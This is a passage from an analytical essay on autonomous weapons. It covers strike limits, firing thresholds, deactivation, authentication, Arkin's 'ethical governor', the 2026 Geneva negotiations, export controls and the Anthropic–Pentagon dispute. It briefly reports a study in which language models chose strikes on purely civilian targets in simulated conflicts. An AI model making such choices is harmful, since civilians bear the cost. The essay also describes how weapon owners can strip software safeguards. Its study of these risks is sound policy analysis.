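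An enemy may want the weapon to kill civilians. US senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary that adversaries could trigger accidents with hastily fielded American weapons to make host countries restrict or end US access to their bases. Tests that only check whether an enemy can hide tanks would miss this kind of attack, in which the enemy makes a bus look like a tank.

### Limits on area, time and number of strikes

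Operating limits reduce the harm from faults that testers have missed, because the weapon does not have to recognise anything correctly to stay within them.

Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM, a missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy can spend more than two and a half hours searching for a target. If the same fault made both classify civilian radars as enemy ones, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find one. Each can hit only one radar, whereas a reusable drone with the same fault could keep firing until it ran out of missiles. Limiting each drone to two strikes would cap its wrong strikes at two, whatever the error rate. But a thousand such drones could still make 2,000 wrong strikes, so Scharre recommends considering the damage that all weapons of one type could do together.

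Area limits fail if the weapon miscalculates its position, as in the earlier example of the drone that hit a tractor in the next valley. Physical limits are more reliable. In still air, a drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and has 20 minutes of battery life cannot travel more than 20 kilometres, even if its navigation fails.

Tight limits can also make a weapon tolerable before engineers fully understand it. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that unpredictability should not be judged alone, and that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if its actual impact is negligible. A drone with a small warhead over an empty sea could meet that standard. Such limits can also make a weapon less useful to the military, because a drone confined to four square kilometres may never find a tank.

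### No learning in the field

Freezing a weapon's software during missions keeps it the same as the version that testers approved.

A frozen model cannot adapt when the enemy repaints its vehicles or winter arrives, so a ban on learning in the field works only if the army retrains the model often and runs the full set of tests on each new version. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, trained the final layer of a general image model on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. They then covered the pictures with increasing amounts of artificial snow. On average, the model kept 54.0% of its clear-picture accuracy before the training but only 36.0% after it, so its average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30% to about 32%.

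Retraining can also make a model worse. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained one detector on civilian drone footage, its score rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on pictures taken from the air but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on those taken from the ground. An army that tested the detector only on aerial pictures would not have noticed the decline.

### Holding fire when the model is uncertain

A recognition model usually gives each possible label a score. Engineers can program the weapon to attack only if the score for a military target is very high and well above the scores for civilian alternatives. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) reports that a ship classifier gave a whaling boat a score of 28% for "training ship", a mostly civilian type, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. A weapon that required a score of 95% for a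 military target would not have attacked the boat.

However, a high score does not guarantee a correct answer. A model may give a bus in snow a score of 99% for "tank" because its training data included no buses in snow. Raising the threshold removes only errors with low scores.

Engineers can add a separate check that compares each new image with the training data and holds fire if the image looks too unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) studies how models handle unfamiliar radar images. Its test set includes 7,200 images of random noise and images of vehicles seen from a steeper angle, which shortens their shadows. The steeper angle is the more realistic test for a weapon, since a check could reject every image of noise and still accept a vehicle whose shadow has the wrong length.

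Holding fire is also not always safe. A drone hunting tanks that wrongly holds fire misses a tank, but if a gun defending a ship does so, the crew may die, so an army will set the gun's firing threshold lower. The measure therefore protects civilians best where missing a target does the army little harm.

### Self-deactivation

A weapon that has lost contact or is still in the field after its mission ends should become harmless without anyone having to find it. Engineers can design it to destroy itself, disarm its fuse or depend on a battery that runs out. Disarming is usually safer than self-destruction, because an explosion can hurt people nearby.

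A 1996 international protocol sets a standard of this kind for landmines. At most one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. With a backup that disarms the mine, at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days, so an army that scattered 10,000 could still leave ten live mines.

A drone can be set to deactivate when a timer expires or when it loses contact with its operator. A timer needs no radio link, and it would have stopped the attack in the earlier example of the drone that struck after a ceasefire, provided someone had set it to expire by noon. Deactivation on loss of contact prevents a drone from attacking unsupervised, but it also lets the enemy disable the whole fleet by jamming it. Armies often want drones to be autonomous so that they can keep working under jamming, which makes this trigger an unlikely choice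 at the front.

### Clearer interfaces

Better screens help people notice mistakes when the system already contains the information that reveals them. The cruiser Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude in its computers, but its large displays did not show whether the aircraft was climbing. For the whaling boat, the software produced a heatmap, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a score. The heatmap showed that the harpoon had raised the military score, which gave the operator a reason to disregard that score.

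But interpreting heatmaps is labour-intensive even for testers, according to Alblas and colleagues, and a supervisor with four seconds to stop an attack has no time for it. An interface may help more before launch. It could warn a commander that nobody has tested the software in snow, or estimate how many civilian vehicles the drone will meet in the chosen area and how many it is likely to hit. The commander could then shrink the area, which requires neither a radio link nor quick reactions.

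### Who holds the keys?

The measures described so far assume that the user wants to spare civilians. A user who does not can widen the search area or lower the threshold. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The army that owns them can change both without changing the software.

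Engineers can stop individual soldiers from changing a weapon's settings. The usual method is to make the weapon's computer run only software with a valid digital signature, a code that can be produced only with a secret key. Only whoever holds the key can then remove any of the safeguards, and in most armies that will be the defence ministry or a contractor working for it.

User authentication keeps a weapon from arming until an authorised person enters a code or inserts a card, and it can require two people for riskier missions. This would hinder someone who stole a drone from a depot. A skilled group could replace the computer that enforces the check, since the module found in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs only a few hundred dollars, but the group would have to supply its own recognition software. Authentication would not have protected civilians in Kherson, because the pilots who hunted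 them were authorised users. Armed groups that build their own drones can also leave authentication out.

Built-in no-strike areas stop the weapon from arming over places on a stored map, such as hospitals or the country's own cities. They can protect civilians from a rogue soldier and from some recognition errors, but a government that wants to attack a city can remove it from the map. They also depend on correct positions and up-to-date maps. At Minab, American records listed the school as part of a naval base, so a no-strike map drawn from the same records would have left it out.

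Tamper-resistant logs make it harder to lie about an attack, though they do not stop one. Each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. A unit commander who lowered the threshold before a massacre could not secretly edit the log to show the original setting. An army that controls the whole system could recalculate all the fingerprints. If an outside body already held a copy of the latest one, that copy would expose the rewriting without revealing military secrets. The army could still switch off logging or refuse to hand over the logs.

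### Remote disabling

A remote off-switch lets someone disable a stolen or malfunctioning weapon, as long as the radio link works. Engineers can remove the need for a link by making the weapon's authorisation expire. If a drone needs a new code every 24 hours, a thief has at most a day to use it.

In principle, a manufacturer that kept the switch or issued the codes could restrain a state. This might work against a government that buys its weapons abroad and lacks the engineers to replace the software. But governments have a strong reason to refuse this arrangement, because an enemy could steal the switch or pressure the company that holds it.

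In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to use contracts to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system, according to LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* concludes that this clause settles, on the government's terms, who controls a deployed system.

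The government has also resisted contractual restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) says the June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. A company can still decline to sell, but the government can look for another supplier.

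### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a more ambitious safeguard, an "ethical governor", which is a separate program between the targeting software and the weapon. When the targeting software proposes an attack, the governor compares it with coded prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the army's rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it violates any of them. The governor also checks that the mission calls for the attack. It then estimates the civilian harm and can choose a smaller munition or cancel the strike.

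If the drone finds a tank parked beside a hospital and the targeting software proposes a strike, the governor detects the hospital on its map and the drone holds fire. Arkin's design also lets an operator overrule a refusal, but only by explicitly accepting responsibility. The governor might therefore deter a soldier who wanted to hit the hospital, but it would not stop one willing to take the blame.

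The governor depends on the information it receives, so if the recognition software has labelled a bus as a tank, the governor applies the rule for tanks. It also needs numbers for judgements that the law leaves to people, such as how many civilian deaths destroying a tank would justify. Language models might not make such judgements any better than fixed rules. In the 14-turn simulated conflicts reported in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Llama 3.1 chose strikes on purely civilian targets an average of 3.5 times per simulation, compared with 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5. Newer models may do better, and choosing targets is a different task from vetoing someone else's choice. But a language model would also be much harder to test than a list of rules.

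As with any built-in refusal, a government that owns the weapon can also change the governor's rules or leave the governor out.

### The measures compared

The table lists what each measure can do if it works properly and nobody has removed it.

| Measure | Against technical unpredictability | Against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Finds common faults in the conditions tested | No direct effect |
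| Limits on area, time and strikes | Cap the harm, even from unknown faults | Restrain users who cannot change them |
| No learning in the field | Keeps the software as tested | No direct effect |
| Holding fire when uncertain | Prevents hesitant errors, but not confident ones | Restrains users who cannot lower the threshold |
| Self-deactivation | Makes lost or leftover weapons safe | Makes abandoned weapons less useful to thieves |
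| Clearer interfaces | Help people who have time to act | Help careless users, but not malicious ones |
| User authentication | No direct effect | Stops thieves, but not authorised users |
| No-strike areas | Protect mapped sites if the position is right | Restrain a rogue soldier, but not whoever controls the map |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Help investigators find faults | Deter individuals, but not an army that withholds the logs |
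| Remote disabling | Stops a faulty weapon if the link works | Stops a thief or rogue unit, but not whoever holds the switch |
| Ethical governor | Blocks some unlawful strikes if recognition is correct | Deters a rogue soldier from overriding it, but does not restrain whoever writes the rules |

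## What can laws and military rules prevent?

Engineering safeguards do little to restrain a government that controls its own weapons' software, so any restraint has to come from law, domestic politics or other states. Law can also require armies that are already careful to run tests they might otherwise skip. Most existing and proposed rules are much better at one of these two tasks than the other.

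### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of the tank-hunting drone would look at how often it mistook other vehicles for tanks, and in what conditions. They might approve it for open country but forbid its use over towns.

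Weapons reviews deal with unpredictability much better than with misuse. Lawyers generally read Article 36 as covering only the use a state normally expects to make of a weapon, because soldiers can use almost any weapon to kill civilians, and reviewers would otherwise have to reject even rifles. The drones that pilots used to hunt civilians in Kherson would probably have passed review.

Each state also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no outside body can overrule the result. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

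Sari points out on EJIL: Talk! that the Geneva definition might also require states to review sensors and software that are not themselves weapons, only because they could feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting. This would make sense where a distant radar's error could cause a wrong strike. But if the network combines different components for each attack, reviewers may never see the combination used in a particular attack.

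### Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the circumstances. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from this approval.

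The directive deals almost entirely with weapons doing something unintended. It also requires commanders to obey the law of war, but that does little to stop a commander who has already decided to break it.

The directive was still in force in July 2026, when Noah Tan argued on Just Security for updating its definitions rather than overhauling them. It has always let the deputy secretary waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but the Pentagon's strategy memorandum of January 2026 made the directive easier to bypass. The memorandum's new board can waive the directive's requirements because they are department policy, not statute. Congress could prevent the board from doing so by writing the requirements into law.

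### The Red Cross's two bans

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for new international rules that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An army could comply by testing a drone more thoroughly or confining it to a smaller area, but would struggle to justify a drone that kept learning in flight.

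The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people, however accurate they are. It would prevent some errors, such as attacks on surrendering soldiers when a sensor does not recognise the surrender. Its more distinctive effect would be to make it unlawful for a government to buy a fleet of drones to hunt down protesters or an ethnic minority, even if the drones identified every target correctly.

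A commander could try to get round the second ban by setting the target profile to "any vehicle", so that the weapon kills people without targeting them directly. The ICRC (2026) therefore also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would rule out attacks on cars and buses, and also on lorries carrying an army's ammunition.

The ban on targeting people would require an army facing an infantry assault to give up a useful weapon, one that might cause less civilian harm than artillery. The closest precedent for states accepting such a loss is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined it, but Russia, China and the United States did not, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack.

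### The Geneva text, clause by clause

On 4 September 2026, the Geneva expert group adopted a report containing a "set of elements" for a possible future instrument. Most of its practical measures address unpredictability.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". This is close to the first ban proposed by the Red Cross, whose working paper for the final session singled it out among the provisions to keep (ICRC, 2026). The paragraph stayed in the draft, and on the last day Türkiye still listed it among the paragraphs worded as a "must", according to a United Nations transcript.

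The December draft supported this prohibition with several measures:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example through real-time learning;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disarm itself;
- realistic testing, training for operators, and steps against biased data and automation bias.

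One of the September changes weakened this part of the text. The December text required states to ensure that the people using a weapon understood its capabilities, limits and likely effects. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new draft required only that these things can be understood (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). An army could meet the new standard by issuing a clear manual, even if the commander never read it.

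Türkiye also put on record a narrow reading of the mission-parameters clause, saying that it does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised. Navigation is fairly harmless, but a weapon allowed to fire to protect itself could attack something its commander never considered.

The paragraph on human control addresses both misuse and technical faults, since a supervisor may catch a fault and a clear chain of command shows whom to punish for an unlawful order. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the final week this had become "control and human judgment", which could be read as allowing a machine to exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because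 the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the paragraph, including its requirement of a "responsible chain of command". Türkiye stated that the paragraph creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

The provisions against misuse mainly restate existing law. The December draft prohibited attacks on civilians, held states and individuals responsible for their decisions, and required states to suppress violations and investigate incidents. The duty to investigate seems to have weakened. In den Bosch said he had adjusted two paragraphs near the end of the text to reflect states' differing obligations, and had reduced one to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

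In den Bosch made a larger change by deleting the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations had objected to "shall" because it is the language of treaties, but he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have, so he left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up in the wrong hands.

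The deleted paragraph would have offered limited protection against misuse because it covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. A manufacturer could still have sold a reliable drone to an army that targets civilians. But it was the only provision on transfers, and without it the text contains little about who can get the weapons.

Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch was also disappointed, but its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Türkiye, by contrast, had joined the consensus on the understanding that even the paragraphs that use "must" reflect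 only each state's existing obligations.

### The November compromise

The text then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, where 128 states take decisions by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news site Jurist. Instead, they gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They won't decide whether it should be binding until the draft is finished.

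The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It had told the preparatory meeting in September that states should choose their own methods of human control and that discussing the subject outside the convention would be counterproductive.

European states took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in leading the push for a binding protocol. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the September report and preserved the consensus behind it. France had accepted the September text but stressed that it was not a treaty. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the November outcome a "significant step forward".

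Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, about half the world's total, that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. But under the consensus rule, a single objection can stop them. The ICRC regretted the result, and Stop Killer Robots criticised it for delaying a ban on weapons that target people. Twelve days later, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, called for states to revisit that ban.

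Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s after the convention's members failed to agree on a ban. They would probably get stronger rules, but without the United States and Russia, which are among the countries most likely to field these weapons in large numbers.

Softer agreements face problems too. In September 2025, an expert commission for REAIM, a series of international conferences on responsible military AI, recommended that AI never be able to authorise a nuclear strike and that states set up a permanent dialogue. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* compares advocating such ideals to "screaming into the void", given Washington's stated aim of dominating autonomous weapons.

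### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States argue that existing international humanitarian law (IHL) is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. IHL already forbids attacks on civilians and the use of indiscriminate weapons, whatever technology an army uses. Russia also says autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm in war.

The attacks in Kherson support the first part of this argument. Attacking pedestrians and ambulances was already a war crime, but the law was not enforced. Another treaty forbidding such attacks would not have stopped the pilots or their commanders.

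Supporters of new rules reply that the law has accountability gaps because its obligations fall on states and individuals rather than machines, in den Bosch told Reuters. Austria is concerned that each country will interpret the existing rules in its own way. One army might send the tank-hunting drone over four square kilometres for forty minutes, while another sends it over a whole district for a week. Both could claim to have anticipated the effects, because existing law sets no limits on area, time or error rate. A treaty could set these limits, or at least require every army to set and record its own.

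The claim that existing law suffices is also a weak argument against a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. Soldiers are generally lawful targets, so an army may use an autonomous weapon against them today if it follows the other rules. A ban would prohibit this use. Whether states should accept that restriction is a question of policy and ethics that citing current law does not settle.

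States could therefore find new rules useful even if they agree that attacks on civilians need no new prohibition. SIPRI notes that states still disagree about which weapons to permit with restrictions. If they agreed on a list of limits, legal reviewers could apply it and courts could use it to judge whether a commander took enough care.

### How could anyone check?

Inspectors can count tanks, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may look the same from outside. Because the Geneva definition depends on a system's capabilities, inspectors would not have to prove how an army meant to use the system. But a software update can add or remove those capabilities in minutes.

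Suppose an army declares that all of its 10,000 drones have software that limits them to two strikes, but has secretly removed the limit from 100. If inspectors test 300 drones chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered drone. But if the army waits until the inspectors have left and then removes the limit from all 10,000, the inspection will find no altered drones.

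Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits because they take longer to change. Inspectors could check whether a drone has a radio link for aborting an attack, how long its battery lasts and how many munitions it carries. Investigators learned something about the drones in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage from their missing antennas, without having to understand the software. A treaty that required a link would be easier to enforce than one that required a careful target profile, although an army could still switch the link off.

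States could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each approved software version with an outside body. If someone later recovered a drone with its memory intact, investigators could use the fingerprint to check whether its software had been changed since approval. This check would not rule out misuse, because the army could have approved a program that attacks any vehicle.

Verification is unlikely to work on a state that refuses access. It suits states that want to reassure one another, and it helps most with harm from technical unpredictability, because careful armies have some interest in showing that their weapons stay within limits. Evidence of misuse will more often come from witnesses, wreckage and intercepted orders.

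### Controls on sales and parts

Export controls address misuse more directly because officials have to consider the buyer as well as the weapon. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids a state to authorise an arms transfer if it knows that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. The state must also refuse if there is an overriding risk of serious violations. It could therefore have to block a sale because of the buyer, even if the weapon performed flawlessly in tests.

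The Arms Trade Treaty does not bind Russia or the United States. It covers military equipment such as combat aircraft, missiles and small arms, but not ordinary camera drones. The UN General Assembly expressed concern in resolution 80/57 that autonomous weapons could spread to unauthorised recipients and non-state groups, but the Assembly cannot license or block a sale.

Cheap commercial parts are much harder to control than finished weapons, as the Chinese drones in Kherson and the American computer in Zaporizhzhia showed. The same parts go into farm machines, cameras and university projects, so a complete ban would seriously damage ordinary trade.

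Controls can still make the parts more expensive and slower to obtain. Suppose a drone costs $2,000 to build, including $300 for its computer. If smuggling triples the price of the computer, the drone costs $2,600, or 30% more. That increase would hardly deter a group that wants ten drones, but it would add $60 million for an army that wants 100,000. Customs officers and suppliers can also notice orders that large more easily. Serial numbers can help investigators trace a part to the reseller who diverted it.

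Officials probably get more from controlling items with fewer civilian uses, such as military explosives, detonators and finished loitering munitions. Software is the least promising target because anyone can copy a recognition program across a border in seconds, and programmers can start from free image-recognition models built for civilian use.

These controls don't make weapons more predictable. They might even make a smuggler's drone less predictable if its builders have to substitute whatever parts they can find.

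### When a supplier sets the rules

Companies can restrict by contract how customers use their products. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on the right to use them for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's case in a public statement on 26 February. His main argument about weapons was that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but that the department had not accepted. He also argued that fully autonomous weapons need proper oversight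 and guardrails that do not yet exist.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. He argued that Anthropic's limits could endanger military operations and that no company should dictate how the department makes operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. The company challenged the decision in court.

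The reliability argument would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough, and testing could show whether they had. The two sides mostly agreed on this, since the department's directive requires realistic tests before the department fields an autonomous weapon. They disagreed about who should judge the results. The company knows more than the department about how its model fails, but less about the battlefield.

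More reliable weapons would increase the danger of misuse, which Amodei had raised in his January essay on drone armies. The ban on mass surveillance rested on a similar concern, because better surveillance software is more useful to a government that wants to suppress its opponents.

The department answers part of this well, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. A supplier that could withdraw its product in the middle of a battle would also be a serious military weakness. But "all lawful purposes" excludes only what the law prohibits. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so the phrase would have covered them even if the department had no plans to build any.

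Anthropic's refusal also had limited effect. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within days. A drone that recognises propane tanks needs only a small vision program, which its builders can get without help from a leading AI company. The ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover decision-support systems, so it would not have kept Claude out of Maven.

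## Which danger is greater, and can reducing one increase the other?

Misuse is probably the greater danger when an autonomous weapon belongs to a government or armed group willing to attack civilians, and technical failure when it belongs to an army that tries to spare them. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) cites estimates from other kinds of warfare that fit this pattern. Gregory McNeal estimated that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification, and Larry Lewis put the share in Afghanistan at 50%. These estimates presumably cover deaths caused by US and allied forces, since insurgents killed many civilians on purpose. In late 2023, the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killing, listed 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed.

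### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, thinks autonomous weapons could eventually reduce both kinds of harm because people behave so badly in war. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), his paper on the subject, relies partly on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Among soldiers, 55% agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, compared with 40% of Marines.

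A robot feels no anger and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has identified a target. Arkin adds that robots working beside soldiers could record and report crimes.

But some of these benefits don't require autonomy. A piloted drone can also record crimes, and its pilot is usually in little danger. The pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson were across a river from their victims and had no need to shoot first. Arkin lists ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and military usefulness, as well as revenge, among the reasons people kill civilians. He points out that artificial intelligence doesn't think this way, but a commander who wants to punish a village only needs a drone that follows its target profile.

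Dawes (2022) argues in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* that atrocities generally come from systems rather than personalities. Research on perpetrators has found that most were ordinary people whose training and surroundings taught them to see their victims as inferior. The same systems would produce autonomous weapons, which would extend what those in charge could do. Dawes may underrate emotion, though. In the Iraq survey, troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

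Arkin's argument is therefore stronger for crimes that soldiers commit in fear or rage than for crimes that their commanders order. His proposals are more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) recommends using autonomous weapons only for narrow missions, alongside soldiers and with human overrides, and in wars between states rather than in counterinsurgencies, where civilians are more often nearby. He supports a moratorium until research shows whether the weapons can protect civilians better than soldiers do. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he warns that using autonomous weapons without precautions could worsen existing abuses.

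### Idealised soldiers and idealised machines

Heller mainly objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. He argues that no such soldier exists. He cites an experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions and did not consider how reliable their sources were. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

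Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller compares real soldiers with an idealised machine. Some of his evidence for accurate recognition comes from companies selling the technology. One firm claimed 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects. Another claimed "nearly 95% certainty" in a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure shows how well a drone would identify fighters under camouflage and smoke. Schwarz and Renic also point to Maven, whose users could approve as many as 80 targets an hour.

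In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller accepts that company claims deserve scepticism. But he argues that armies cannot train soldiers realistically either, because no exercise can safely reproduce the fear of death, whereas developers can put a machine through far more situations. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where the state can prove that it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He expects some weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, grants in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the case for them in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

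Heller's standard is sensible, but, as Bo objects, nobody has good enough statistics on human errors to apply it. Heller points to psychological experiments and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot, but a soldier who shoots accurately can still choose the wrong person. The standard also assumes that the user is trying to obey the law, so it does not account for a commander who sets a very accurate weapon to attack civilians.

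A different objection would apply even to a machine that obeyed the law better than any soldier. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that the law permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so it matters that people can show more restraint than the law requires. Heller discusses an example from Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said that they should have killed him, because he would now reveal the position of their trenches. The example shows that mercy can endanger others, but not that it usually does. The objection is a reason to keep people involved in attacks on individuals, but it has little bearing on a gun that shoots down missiles.

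### Errors that repeat and killing that becomes routine

Paul Scharre argues against relying on machines alone because of the scale at which they could fail. In Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, he writes that an autonomous weapon could work perfectly 99.99% of the time and still fail very badly the rest of the time. Many weapons could also fail together, as with the 1,000 drones running identical software. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Foreign Policy (2018) notes that battlefields have none.

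On the other hand, once engineers find a shared fault, they can correct it in every drone, which is easier than removing a bias from every officer. Scharre asks what we should think of self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90% if a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remained. By number of deaths alone, the cars are clearly better. The comparison is less reassuring for weapons, because an enemy will look for the remaining faults and try to trigger them.

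Scale makes misuse worse too, because a commander can copy an unlawful target profile to a thousand drones as easily as a programmer can copy a mistake. Scharre's argument is therefore a good reason to limit how many drones an army launches at once, but it does not show that failure is the greater danger. Scharre favours combining people and machines, and thinks autonomy could prevent some deliberate war crimes.

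Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, are more worried about too little emotion than too much. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against killing. In authorisation, an authority orders or approves the violence, so those who carry it out feel less responsible. Routinisation breaks the killing into small technical tasks that give people little occasion to ask moral questions. Dehumanisation denies victims their status as people. In an autonomous attack, the operator may defer to the software's apparent authority, focus only on following a procedure, and see the victims as data. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) applies the same ideas to "moral deskilling", in which people lose practice in making moral judgements.

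Renic and Schwarz's historical examples include the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead. This gave troops a reason to kill anyone who might be an enemy and include them in the count. But people did this without autonomous weapons, so the example shows the danger of bad goals and incentives more clearly than the danger of autonomy. Heller also asks why war would stay humane if a person made each decision to kill, given how often people have massacred civilians.

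The American drone programme is a closer comparison. The US government first justified targeted killings as attacks on confirmed, high-level terrorists, but Renic and Schwarz report that its standards slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. Human pilots controlled these drones, and policy changes may explain much of why standards slipped. Still, the example suggests that making a weapon easier to use can lead people to use it more often and against more kinds of target.

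### How more reliable weapons could cause more harm

Greater use can cancel the benefit of greater reliability. Suppose an army uses a weapon 1,000 times. Its users misuse it in 1% of cases, harming 20 civilians each time, and it fails in 4%, harming 5 each time:

- Misuse: 1,000 × 0.01 × 20 = 200 people.
- Failure: 1,000 × 0.04 × 5 = 200 people.

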